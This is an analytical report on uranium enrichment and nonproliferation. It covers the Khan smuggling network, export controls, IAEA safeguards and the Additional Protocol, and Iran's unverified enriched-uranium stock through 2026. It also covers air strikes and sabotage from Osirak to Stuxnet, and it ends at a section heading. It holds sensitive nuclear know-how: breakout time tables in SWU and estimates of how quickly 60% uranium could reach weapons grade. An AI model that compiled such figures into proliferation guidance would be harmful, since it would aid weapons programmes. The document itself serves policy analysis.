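The network got around the NSG by working through places with weak export laws. The Wilson Center's *The Black Market in Nuclear Technology* names Dubai, Malaysia and South Africa. According to Dawn, Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, said that a part might be designed in one country, made in a second, shipped through a third and assembled in a fourth for use in a fifth. A deal could go through without any one government seeing all of it, and some of the countries involved had no adequate law against the part that took place on their territory.

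The Khan network's customers were building closely related machines, so they needed the same parts. As Montgomery explains, once intelligence services knew how to recognize those parts, an order for them anywhere was a warning sign. American and British services knew by 2000 that Khan was shipping technology to Libya, and they had informers inside the network. They let it run for several more years, until they thought it was too dangerous to leave alone.

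In late September 2003, the BBC China, a German-owned ship, was discovered to be carrying centrifuge parts from Dubai to Libya. The German government and the shipping company helped divert it, and on 4 October it docked at Taranto in southern Italy. Authorities there removed five containers holding thousands of parts from a Malaysian factory. American officials told reporters the cargo was worth tens of millions of dollars, according to HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya’s hand*.

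Libya announced in December that it was giving up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. The same officials called the seizure one factor in the decision. Negotiations had begun before the ship sailed, but the seizure gave the United States and Britain physical proof they could show the Libyans without exposing their informers, and it made denial pointless. Pakistan arrested Khan early in 2004, and he confessed on television.

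The operation broke up the network, but Iran and North Korea, Khan's other two customers, already had what he had sold them. Iran has since developed at least ten models of centrifuge. The seized shipment was the fourth from the Malaysian factory, and inspectors later reported that one container of parts had stayed on board unnoticed and reached Libya in March 2004, according to the Mail & Guardian. Libya had renounced its programme by then; otherwise, the intelligence services' decision to wait before acting would have looked much riskier.

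In April 2004 the United Nations Security Council responded to the A. Q. Khan network with Resolution 1540, which requires every state to outlaw helping private groups obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to maintain effective export controls. The resolution also binds countries that make or tranship parts but have no nuclear industry, whereas the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines apply only to governments that choose to follow them. Malaysia passed a law on strategic exports in 2010. The resolution leaves enforcement to each government, and enforcing such a law requires customs officers who can recognise a centrifuge part.

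### Did the controls buy time?

Kemp argues that export controls could not deny a state any material it needs for a basic centrifuge. In the study that MIT News reported, he concludes that the policies in force in 2014 would not have prevented past centrifuge programmes. He thinks a lack of access to technology once held countries back, but stopped doing so in the 1970s and 1980s. If he is right about the dates, the NSG agreed its dual-use list too late to keep the simplest centrifuges from states that wanted them.

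Kemp would still keep the controls. According to Nextgov, he accepts that they limit the spread of high-performance centrifuges and of other ways to make weapons material, and that they added to the difficulties of badly organised programmes in Libya and Iraq. Jenkins takes a similar view, arguing that a state that cannot buy a centrifuge has to develop one and spend time finding out why it fails.

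The political scientist Lisa Langdon Koch gives controls more credit. In *Frustration and Delay* (2019) she finds that they slow nuclear programmes even when they do not stop them. A government that is refused a part has to find another seller, accept a worse part or learn to make its own. Each takes time and may introduce new faults. Koch has also described weapons programmes as a series of decisions to speed up or turn back. On that view, a delay can matter even if the engineers would eventually succeed, because it gives leaders more chances to change their minds.

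Kemp and Koch disagree less than they seem to. Kemp's best cases are industrial countries that worked alone, while most states that wanted a first weapon looked for help abroad, which left them exposed to controls. The Belfer Center points out that even China, India and Pakistan, which have sophisticated industries, still buy dual-use goods illegally. This is evidence that imports are worth some trouble and risk to them, but not that they need the imports, since a government may smuggle a part simply because making it would take longer or cost more.

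The length of the delay is harder to estimate. Hymans found that weapons projects begun after 1970 took much longer than earlier ones. Supplier controls were tightening in those years, but American sanctions were growing too. In an ISSF discussion of a book on those sanctions, the reviewer MacDonald notes that their effect is difficult to separate from that of the NSG. Pakistan's delay is weak evidence that controls worked, because Pakistan did much of its early buying before most of the relevant goods were controlled. Its choice of a difficult centrifuge probably delayed it more than controls did.

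Export controls also strengthen the warning that foreign purchases give. An order for an unusual machine part would otherwise be one of thousands, but controls force the buyer either to apply for a licence and explain what the part is for, or to smuggle it and risk attracting the attention of an intelligence service. The BBC China is the best example. North Korea's order for metal tubes of a telltale size was also an important clue to its centrifuge programme, but Montgomery thinks other governments could have made better use of it.

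Export controls give no warning of an enrichment program when a state makes all its equipment at home. Strict controls may encourage this by pushing a patient government towards simple centrifuges, which are the hardest to control and leave no trail of orders. When China banned the export of a long list of weapons-related goods to North Korea, the country had already been running a centrifuge plant for years, and *Quartz's North Korea doesn’t need China’s exports to build its nuclear weapons program* expressed doubt that the ban would have much effect.

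Montgomery asks whether refusing to sell is always wise. Exports can make a country dependent on its supplier, discourage it from developing its own technology, and let the supplier watch what it does. A ban gives up these benefits and may also reveal which goods are worth having. Selling a complete enrichment plant is plainly riskier than selling a machine tool with many civilian uses. The case for refusing to sell the tool is less clear, and the NSG handles such goods through case-by-case licensing.

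Smugglers also adapt faster than governments update control lists. *A Resilience Framework for Understanding Illicit Nuclear Procurement Networks* argues that policymakers end up reacting to new methods of buying because they have paid too little attention to how the networks learn. The NSG's history supports this. Still, a control that comes too late for one country can be in place before the next starts buying, and nobody has found another network like Khan's in the two decades since his arrest. RUSI warns that North Korea could start one, since it has already exported a reactor to Syria.

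### Fuel without a national plant

Suppliers can also try to make a national enrichment plant unnecessary. Most countries with reactors buy enrichment abroad, and as long as that supply is reliable, a government that wants its own plant has trouble explaining why. The United Arab Emirates promised in 2009 not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel, and it runs its reactors on imported fuel. The promise was easier to make because the country had no enrichment plant to give up.

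A country that imports its reactor fuel has to trust that the supply will continue. Iran invested in France's Georges Besse plant in the 1970s but, after its 1979 revolution, never received enriched uranium from it. Iranian officials have cited this ever since as a reason to enrich at home. The IAEA now keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for countries that lose their supply for political reasons. It holds enough to run one large reactor for a few years, so it could help a country through a dispute but could not replace the market. Since the break with Russia, buyers have also been reminded that politics can disrupt supply from even a large, established producer.

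Price is a poor argument against a national enrichment plant, because even a very inefficient one would add little to the cost of nuclear power. The 140,000 SWU that a large reactor needs each year would cost $15 million at the average price American utilities paid in 2025. If the reactor produces about 8 billion kWh a year, enrichment adds roughly 0.2 cents per kWh. Tripling the cost of enrichment would add another 0.4 cents, which would raise the cost of producing electricity by about 8% if it started at 5 cents per kWh, and by less if it started higher.

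Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that civilian nuclear power adds to a country's technical ability but also makes a secret weapons programme alongside it more likely to be detected. If so, refusing all nuclear trade would make it harder for other governments to see what the country is doing.

If a country insists on enriching uranium at home, a supplier can provide the centrifuges as sealed units, which the customer runs but may not open. France's current plant uses Urenco's technology under an agreement meant to keep the design from France. Russia supplied centrifuge plants to China on similar terms. China later developed its own machines, but it had been working on centrifuges since 1961, so its success is weak evidence of how well the seals worked. If the supplier leases the units instead of selling them, it also keeps ownership and can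 refuse to replace those that break.

Sealed centrifuges protect the design, and a customer that buys them skips the years of development in which its engineers would have learned to build their own. But a government could still expel the supplier's staff and make weapons-grade uranium for as long as the centrifuges kept running, and other governments would need to notice the change within weeks.

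## Can inspectors catch enrichment for weapons?

Inspectors are good at noticing when a state misuses an enrichment plant they visit regularly, but they have a poor record of finding plants that nobody has told them about. Centrifuges make both misuse and secret plants harder to detect. Once a government shuts inspectors out, they can do little except report it. IAEA inspectors visited Iran's nuclear sites almost daily until June 2025, but in November 2026 the agency still could not establish where Iran's highly enriched uranium was.

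### What inspectors check

NPT members without nuclear weapons must declare all their nuclear material to the IAEA and let it check the declaration. The agency calls these accounts and inspections *safeguards*. Inspectors aim to detect the loss of a significant quantity of material early enough for other governments to act, which should deter a government that expects to get caught. They cannot confiscate uranium or close a plant themselves.

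How quickly inspectors need to detect missing uranium depends on how enriched it is. A state could turn highly enriched uranium into weapon parts within weeks, so the IAEA's guidelines call for checking it every month, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Low-enriched uranium would need further enrichment first, so the agency aims to detect a loss within a year.

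The basic method is bookkeeping. The operator of a plant records all the uranium that enters and leaves, and inspectors verify the records with their own measurements:

missing uranium = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The uranium entering an enrichment plant should match the uranium that leaves or remains inside, but no measurement is exact. A plant that fuels one large reactor takes in roughly 180 tonnes of natural uranium a year, containing about 1,300 kg of uranium-235. If the measurements are accurate to 0.2%, about what the IAEA expects of an enrichment plant, the uncertainty is less than 3 kg. For a plant as large as Urenco's at Eunice, it is about 80 kg. That is slightly more than the 75 kg of uranium-235 that the agency treats as a significant quantity in low-enriched uranium, so bookkeeping alone cannot rule out a diversion of that size at the largest plants.

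Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container, and a camera records what happens between visits. As long as both work, inspectors don't have to measure everything again at each visit. The IAEA calls this unbroken record *continuity of knowledge*. If the record has a gap, inspectors have to do a full count again, and they may not be able to tell whether the operator is showing them everything.

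Inspectors also wipe surfaces inside a plant with cloths, and laboratories measure the isotopes in single particles of dust. In early 2023, particles from Iran's plant at Fordow contained almost 84% uranium-235, although Iran had declared enrichment only to 60%. Iran blamed unintended fluctuations, and inspectors found no stock of uranium at the higher level. The samples revealed enrichment that the accounts would have missed, but they could not show whether Iran had intended it.

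### Breakout from a declared plant

*Breakout* means using a declared civilian plant to make weapons material faster than other governments can respond. Gaseous diffusion plants were badly suited to breakout because they held so much gas that a change in the enrichment level took weeks or months to work through all the stages. A centrifuge plant holds very little gas and can adjust within hours or days.

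A breakout takes roughly the remaining separative work divided by the plant's capacity. The table assumes a plant that can do 5,000 SWU a year, a small fraction of what one large reactor needs. It uses the same 0.3% tails as the earlier calculations and leaves out any time the operator needs to rearrange the plant.

| Starting material | Uranium needed for one significant quantity | Work remaining | Time |
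|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 6,060 kg | 5,400 SWU | 13 months |
| 4% uranium-235 | 670 kg | 1,800 SWU | 4 months |
| 20% | 127 kg | 510 SWU | 5 weeks |
| 60% | 42 kg | 126 SWU | 9 days |

Monthly visits would probably catch a breakout that started from reactor fuel. A state with enough uranium enriched to 60% could finish between visits, even with this modest plant. Iran had much more capacity. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (November 2024) estimated that Iran could make its first 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium in a week or less, using only part of its 60% stock and a few of its cascades. The IAEA might not notice in time if Iran delayed the inspectors.

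Such estimates can make a bomb sound closer than it is, because they leave out the work of building the weapon. Refusing to let inspectors in would itself be a warning, and enough material for one bomb may not justify a state's risk of being attacked. Nobody has yet caught a state breaking out at an enrichment plant under safeguards.

North Korea did something similar with plutonium. At the end of 2002 it expelled the inspectors and removed their seals from a store of used reactor fuel. It then separated the plutonium for its first bomb. Other governments knew almost immediately what was happening and still did not prevent it, since timely detection helps only if someone is willing and able to respond.

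### Plants nobody declared

A government that does not want to alarm its inspectors can build a second plant and not declare it. This was barely possible with diffusion, because a diffusion plant uses about 10,000 watts per square metre of floor, so it needs high-capacity power lines and has to get rid of all that energy as heat. A centrifuge plant uses about 160 watts per square metre, which is within the range of ordinary light industry. A 600-square-metre centrifuge plant, about the size of a large school cafeteria, would use less than 100 kilowatts.

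Centrifuge plants also release very little uranium, because the gas in the centrifuges is at far below atmospheric pressure and leaks mostly let air in. Satellites and air sampling are therefore much less useful for detecting centrifuge plants than for detecting reactors or reprocessing plants, which give off a lot of heat or radioactive gas.

A hidden enrichment plant still needs uranium, machines and people. Inspectors make such a plant harder to supply by keeping track of mines, conversion plants and centrifuge workshops. But until the 1990s they had little right to do so, and they missed much of Iraq's secret enrichment work.

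Through the 1980s the IAEA regularly inspected Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre. In November 1990 inspectors counted the French and Russian HEU fuel there and found all of it. Iraq was meanwhile developing calutrons and centrifuges to enrich uranium for weapons, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha that it had not declared and that inspectors had no routine right to enter.

After the 1991 war the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq. In June a team photographed trucks carrying calutron equipment away from a military site while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Within months, inspectors had uncovered most of the programme. But Iraq did not admit its wartime plan to use the reactor fuel in a bomb until 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

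Inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 and reported the following March that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States invaded anyway, searched the country and found none. The inspectors had been right about the most disputed nuclear case of the time, though they had far better access in Iraq than they get in most countries.

### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA responded to Iraq with the *Additional Protocol*, a supplementary agreement whose model text it approved in 1997. A state that accepts it has to tell the agency about its uranium mines, its nuclear research and any workshops that make centrifuge parts, even if they contain no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take samples. The protocol is voluntary. More than 140 states have brought it into force, but Brazil, which has a centrifuge plant, has long declined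 to do so.

In countries without the Additional Protocol, the IAEA can normally confirm only that declared material is still in peaceful use. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) states that the agency cannot give credible assurance that Iran has no undeclared material until the protocol applies there again. Iran followed the protocol voluntarily from December 2003 to February 2006, and again under the 2015 nuclear deal until February 2021.

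When an opposition group revealed the plant at Natanz in August 2002, Iran had not clearly broken the rules by building it in secret. Its agreement with the IAEA required it to submit design information only 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive. In 2003 Iran accepted a stricter rule, modified Code 3.1, which requires a state to report a new plant as soon as it decides to build one. Iran stopped applying this rule in February 2021, although the IAEA holds that it had no right to do so.

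Inspectors did better once they knew where to look. In 2003 they asked to take samples at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran. Iran delayed them and renovated the building before they could take samples, but they still found enriched uranium. Iran then admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium gas and had failed to report the tests as required. Some of the highly enriched uranium particles found in Iran had probably arrived on second-hand parts from Pakistan, so particles can reveal secret work without proving who enriched the uranium.

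In September 2009, the United States, Britain and France revealed Iran's next hidden plant, at Fordow. They already knew about it from their intelligence services, and Iran had informed the IAEA a few days before their announcement. The plant was to hold about 3,000 centrifuges, far too few to fuel a power station but enough to make weapons material.

In all these cases the first lead came from outside routine inspections: from a war, a defector, an opposition group or spies. Inspectors also missed Libya's programme for about twenty years. Nobody can count the undiscovered plants, but the known cases suggest that inspectors depend heavily on intelligence to find a small centrifuge plant. They can then use samples and records to establish what the plant is for, and other governments are more likely to believe this evidence than a spy's report.

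Inspectors can also use the protocol to uncover past undeclared nuclear work. Crisis Group records that in September 2020 they used it to take samples at one of two suspect sites in Iran, weeks after Iran agreed to let them in. Samples from both sites contained processed uranium. Iran never gave an explanation that satisfied the IAEA, and in June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, citing undeclared material and activities at several sites. The case took more than five years, and much of the work in question dated from before 2004.

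### The 2015 deal

In 2015 the American government thought that Iran's roughly 19,000 centrifuges could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in two to three months. That July, Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to accept limits in return for relief from sanctions. It could use only 5,060 first-generation centrifuges for enrichment, enrich to no more than 3.67%, and keep no more than about 200 kg of enriched uranium. It also had to stop enriching uranium at Fordow.

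The American government said these limits would extend the breakout time to at least a year, and simple arithmetic supports it. The permitted machines could do perhaps 4,000 to 5,000 SWU a year. The permitted stock already contained about 940 of the 5,400 SWU needed for a significant quantity. The remaining 4,450 or so would take the machines between 11 and 13 months.

The inspections also went further than the Additional Protocol. Inspectors could monitor Iran's uranium supply for 25 years and its production of centrifuge rotors for 20, so Iran would have needed secret sources of both to run a secret plant. The IAEA (2025) estimated that verifying the deal and the protocol cost it €10.4 million a year in 2025, and it depended on voluntary contributions for almost half of that.

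Critics of the Iran nuclear deal objected that some of its limits on centrifuges would expire after about ten years, and the main limits on enrichment after fifteen. The deal also let Iran keep improving its centrifuges. These weaknesses had little to do with the deal's collapse. The IAEA was still reporting that Iran kept to the main limits when President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018. Iran began exceeding them in 2019 and started enriching uranium to 60% in April 2021. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* calls the agreement defunct.

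Iran cut off the inspectors' access in stages. After February 2021 they could no longer visit the workshops that make and test centrifuges. Later that year Grossi, the head of the IAEA, warned that he was losing confidence in the agency's continuity of knowledge because Iran would not let inspectors reach their monitoring equipment, a warning Crisis Group also records. In June 2022 Iran removed all the cameras and other equipment the agency had installed under the deal. The IAEA (2025) says that, as a result, it will never be able to reconstruct how many centrifuges Iran made.

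The Iran nuclear deal is good evidence that intrusive inspections work while a government accepts them. For about three years, Iran had a large nuclear industry, a long breakout time and inspectors in its workshops. But Iran accepted the inspections in exchange for sanctions relief, and it began to cut them back after the United States stopped providing that relief.

### The uranium nobody can find

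On 12 June 2025, the day the IAEA's board found Iran in breach, Iran told the agency that it had another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but that day Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign against Iran, which the United States later joined. The agency had withdrawn all its inspectors by the end of the month.

The agency's last estimate of Iran's stock, for 13 June 2025, is 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this HEU, and the IAEA estimated the rest from information Iran had provided and the plants' past operation. The 440.9 kg contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Grossi told the Associated Press that it could be enough for as many as ten bombs. Nobody outside Iran can confirm how much survived the bombing, though news reports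 often treat the figure as Iran's present stock.

Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law in July 2025. In September it agreed with Grossi in Cairo on a way to resume inspections. Grossi told the board in November that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites (IAEA, 2025). The board then passed a resolution demanding more information, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement over. Iran never let inspectors into the bombed sites.

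In February 2026 commercial satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic near the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored its uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The images could not show what the vehicles carried. New American and Israeli attacks began on 28 February, and the agency again stopped its inspections. When they resumed in June, inspectors could visit only the undamaged Bushehr power station, which runs on Russian fuel.

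According to Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian version of the IAEA's November report, Trump and Iran's president signed a memorandum on 17 June that envisaged diluting the stock inside Iran under the agency's supervision. Trump declared it over on 8 July.

On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. In 2006 a similar report led to binding demands and then to sanctions. This time Russia and China voted against the report, and both can veto action by the Council. Such action is therefore unlikely, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

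In its report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA said that inspectors still could not verify the HEU and did not know where another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium was, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Grossi wrote that the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted material, but the agency has presented no evidence of diversion. In June he had described a "widespread impression" that the stock was still near Isfahan.

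Iran has not declared the new plant's location, which adds to the uncertainty. Diplomats believe it is in the Isfahan tunnels, but a senior diplomat told Reuters that its location and condition remained unknown (*IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Iran says the plant was attacked. Iranian officials also say the country no longer enriches uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, but inspectors cannot check that either.

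Breakout and hidden plants are separate problems as long as inspectors control the stock of enriched uranium. Iran's missing HEU combines them, because a hidden plant could enrich it further. If the stock survived, each significant quantity would need only about 126 more SWU. A secret plant with a tenth of the capacity of Kemp's minimal one could do that in less than three months. Inspectors have not seen Iran's centrifuge workshops since 2021.

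At the board meeting the following week, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of stonewalling and said there was no technical reason to keep inspectors out (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that the attacks had caused the loss of knowledge and that Iran would not accept both bombing and demands for details of its sites (Mehr News Agency, *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*).

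Najafi is right that the IAEA could still verify the declared uranium just before the attacks. Iran also has some reason to fear that details of its sites would help its enemies choose targets, since Trump continues to threaten the sites and the United States has offered up to $20 million for information. But the attacks cannot explain why Iran removed the cameras in 2022 or kept the centrifuge workshops closed to inspectors from 2021. The IAEA says no state may suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances, but it cannot enforce this.

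Grossi has proposed that inspectors return gradually, in a way that takes Iran's security concerns into account. They could then measure whatever uranium Iran showed them. South Africa offers some hope that they could do more. After it gave up its weapons, it opened its sites and production records to the IAEA, which reconstructed how much HEU it had made and found its declaration consistent with the evidence. But South Africa had not lost material in an air raid. If Iran showed inspectors less than 440.9 kg, they would have to work out whether the rest was under rubble, had leaked away or was somewhere they had not seen.

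## Have sabotage and air strikes stopped enrichment programmes?

Air strikes have stopped two reactor projects, but neither strikes nor sabotage alone is known to have ended a centrifuge programme. Israel destroyed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and neither country replaced its reactor. A computer worm broke perhaps a thousand of Iran's centrifuges around 2009, but Iran later installed many more. The Israeli and American attacks of June 2025 did far more damage and probably put Iran's known enrichment plants out of action. But Iran may still have its highly enriched uranium, most of its engineers and some spare machines, which could be enough to start again in secret.

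Governments have rarely attacked nuclear sites. *Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) studied 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007. It found that peacetime strikes caused modest delays, while wartime strikes were less effective, often because the attackers missed or did not know where the important sites were. The evidence on peacetime strikes is thin, because the only examples are Israel's strikes on Iraq and Syria, and both hit reactors rather than enrichment plants.

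### Osirak

Iraq agreed to buy the Osirak reactor from France in 1975. It had asked for a type that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight weapons a year, but France sold it a research reactor much worse at making plutonium. In April 1979 Israeli agents damaged the reactor cores with explosives at La Seyne-sur-Mer, near Toulon, before France could ship them. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli aircraft destroyed the main reactor in less than two minutes, before it had started operating.

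Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005), doubts that the Osiraq reactor would have given Iraq a bomb soon. Estimates of how much plutonium it could produce ranged from 1 kg a year (CIA) to 8 kg a year (Israel), so one significant quantity (8 kg) would have taken between one and eight years. Iraq would also have had to deceive the French technicians who worked at the reactor every day. Making plutonium for one weapon would have meant moving highly radioactive uranium rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. It would also have used far more fuel than research did, and France could have stopped supplying that fuel.

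After the raid, Saddam Hussein brought back Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, whom he had imprisoned in 1979. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the NPT, so that inspectors would confirm that the reactor was gone while Iraq worked on a bomb elsewhere. According to Reiter, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The $10 billion figure is doubtful, since Hymans puts the cost of the whole project at roughly $1 billion. But analysts agree that the programme grew a great deal.

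Braut-Hegghammer goes further in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), using new Iraqi sources to conclude that the raid triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. In her account, Iraq wanted the reactor mainly to teach its engineers skills they would need if Iraq ever obtained a better one. Reiter dates the weapons effort earlier, because Saddam reportedly ordered his scientists in December 1979 to build a bomb. That report comes from Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi physicist whom several people who knew the programme have accused of exaggeration or worse.

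Kenneth Pollack, a former member of the US National Security Council staff, defends the raid because he thinks it delayed Iraq's programme until other measures could stop it. Iraq had no nuclear weapon when it fought Iran in the 1980s or the American-led coalition in 1991, and after that war inspectors and sanctions kept it from building one. Jeremy Tamsett adds that the raid forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which proved too difficult. Braut-Hegghammer agrees that the new route was harder and slower. Reiter replies that Tamsett puts the reactor's output at 25 kg of plutonium a year, three times Israel's own estimate.

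The value of the delay depends largely on how close Iraq was to a bomb in 1991. Jafar expected a secret plant of 1,000 centrifuges to be ready by 1993 or 1994. If he was right, Israel had destroyed a reactor with many foreign technicians on site, and Iraq was about to replace it with a plant that no outsiders were watching. If Hymans is right that Iraq was nowhere near success, the raid led Saddam to spend heavily on work his country could not do. Pollack's argument also relies on luck, because nobody in 1981 could have known that Saddam would invade Kuwait and lose.

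Force eventually ended Iraq's centrifuge programme, but air strikes were only partly responsible. In 1991 the coalition failed to destroy many of Iraq's nuclear plants because it did not know that they existed or where they were, according to *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012). Inspectors found most of the programme only after Iraq had lost the war and had to let them in.

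### Syria's reactor

In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was secretly building with North Korean help at al-Kibar, in the eastern province of Deir el-Zour. Syria levelled the site and never fully answered the IAEA's questions about it (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Inspectors got full access to the suspected sites only in 2026, after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad. They confirmed that Syria had been building a reactor and had also hidden a fuel factory and a fuel store. The IAEA's chief, Rafael Grossi, said the reactor was almost complete and of a type that is very efficient at making weapons material, but he would not judge what Syria had intended to do with it (Murphy, 2026, *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*).

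Syria is the best case for air strikes. A few research and storage sites survived, but they were mostly inactive, according to Ya Libnan's *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026). Unlike Iraq, Syria did not start a larger programme after the raid. The civil war that began in 2011 would have made doing so very difficult, so the raid deserves most credit for the four years before the war.

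The inspectors also found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, most of it made into reactor fuel. Once the reactor was gone, Syria could not turn this fuel into plutonium, and the fuel was still in storage almost two decades later. A state with a conversion plant and centrifuges could have used the same uranium to make about 12 significant quantities of HEU, but Syria had given up its centrifuge work early.

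### Sabotage at Natanz

The Stuxnet computer worm attacked the equipment that controlled Iran's centrifuges at Natanz. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has admitted writing it. The worm made the centrifuges spin at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Montgomery notes that intelligence about the technology Khan sold to Iran helped the saboteurs.

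The Stuxnet worm probably delayed Iran's enrichment programme by months rather than years. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that it may have broken about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, roughly a tenth of those installed. Iran's first-generation machines often broke anyway, so the worm may not have caused all the losses. Iran still made more low-enriched uranium in 2010 than in 2009, and by 2015 it had about 19,000 centrifuges.

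In April 2021 an explosion cut the power at Natanz and damaged many more centrifuges. Iran blamed Israel, and within days it began enriching uranium to 60%. President Hassan Rouhani presented the move as an answer to the sabotage, though Iran may have wanted 60% uranium as a bargaining chip anyway. If the saboteurs hoped to keep Iran further from a bomb, they failed, because enriching to 60% moved it closer to weapons-grade uranium than losing some replaceable centrifuges set it back.

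### The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026

On 13 June 2025 Israel destroyed the above-ground enrichment plant at Natanz and cut the power to the halls underground. It also killed more than ten nuclear scientists. On 22 June American aircraft dropped bombs designed for buried targets on Natanz and Fordow, and missiles struck Isfahan, where Iran converted uranium into gas. Grossi thought the underground centrifuges had probably suffered severe damage, because a sudden loss of power or a strong shock can wreck machines that spin so fast.

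The Institute for Science and International Security judged that the attacks had effectively destroyed Iran's enrichment programme, but warned that enriched uranium and uninstalled centrifuges remained. A leaked early American intelligence assessment put the delay at a few months, while the Pentagon later said up to two years. Grossi said Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months. These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because getting a few cascades running takes much less time than rebuilding an industry of roughly 20,000 machines.

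The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Iran responded by firing missiles and drones and effectively closing the Strait of Hormuz. A ceasefire followed in April. Inspectors have not been inside the bombed enrichment plants since June 2025, so there is no reliable independent measure of how much the second campaign added to the damage.

| Part of Iran's programme | Condition at the end of 2026 |
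|---|---|
| Enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow | Badly damaged in June 2025 and not known to be working |
| Conversion plant at Isfahan | Badly damaged in June 2025 |
| Enrichment plant announced in June 2025 | Location and condition unknown |
| Highly enriched uranium | Unverified since June 2025 |
| Spare centrifuges and parts | Number unknown, because Iran closed its workshops to inspectors in 2021 |
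| Skills | Several leading scientists dead, but most of the workforce probably alive |

The enriched uranium matters most, because destroying a plant does not undo the enrichment it has already done. Making 440.9 kg of uranium at 60% takes about 55,000 SWU, or 11 years' output from a plant with a capacity of 5,000 SWU a year. Enriching all of it to weapons-grade would take only about 1,300 SWU more. Iran would still need a small working plant and access to the uranium, which may be under rubble, and would then have to build a weapon.

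Iran's skills would also be hard to destroy. Killing experienced scientists removes tacit knowledge and could badly hurt a small programme. But Iran has run centrifuges for about twenty years, and many of its engineers must know how to build and repair them.

Before these attacks, many analysts doubted that bombing would work. Fuhrmann and Kreps argued in 2012 that Iran had spread its plants over several sites, might have secret ones and could rebuild without foreign suppliers. The 2025 attacks reached the known plants better than this argument suggests, but its other two points still apply. In the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011), Braut-Hegghammer suggested that strikes are most likely to discourage a state that has hardly begun, and could speed up the programme of one that already knows how to make fissile material, as Iran clearly does. Nobody has published evidence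 that Iran has decided to build a bomb since the 2025 attacks, though outsiders would now be less likely to notice.

### Talks and threats

Iran and the United States were still deadlocked at the start of December 2026. In June their negotiators were discussing the uranium stock, limits on enrichment, snap inspections and the dismantling of important sites, according to Ynet's *US-Iran talks narrowed to four nuclear issues before attacks* (2026). The memorandum they signed that month soon collapsed. News reports in the autumn described a draft under which Iran might send its enriched uranium abroad, and a proposal to cap enrichment at 3.67%, the limit in the 2015 deal.

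Iran's foreign ministry denied on 15 November that it was discussing any nuclear details, and has said it will not do so until the conflict ends and the United States lifts its naval blockade (Sputnik's *Iran Has Not Been Holding Talks Concerning Its Nuclear Program Lately* (2026)). The United States wants written guarantees that Iran will eliminate its stock of enriched uranium and not resume enrichment, according to Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*. Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said Iran would negotiate about its uranium enriched to 60% but would not send it abroad. He also asked why Iran should sign anything when fighting had resumed 15 days after the June agreement.

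On 1 December a Qatari official said the United States and Iran were still exchanging messages. By then their main dispute was over the Strait of Hormuz, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). A few days earlier, Trump had said that any new strike would hit Pickaxe Mountain, where Iran has dug tunnels near Natanz, but that he had seen no real activity there (Sky News Arabia).

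Iranian politicians have often threatened to leave the NPT, and members of parliament began preparing a bill to do so in June 2025. Iran had not left by November 2026, when the IAEA was still reporting on it as a member. Rouhani said in 2021 that Iran could enrich to 90% if it needed to. Its present government says that it is not enriching any uranium and that its programme is peaceful. The threats may be meant mainly for bargaining, but if Iran has a working cascade, it could quickly enrich its 60% uranium to 90%, because 98% of the separative work is already done.

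### Why reactors are easier to destroy for good

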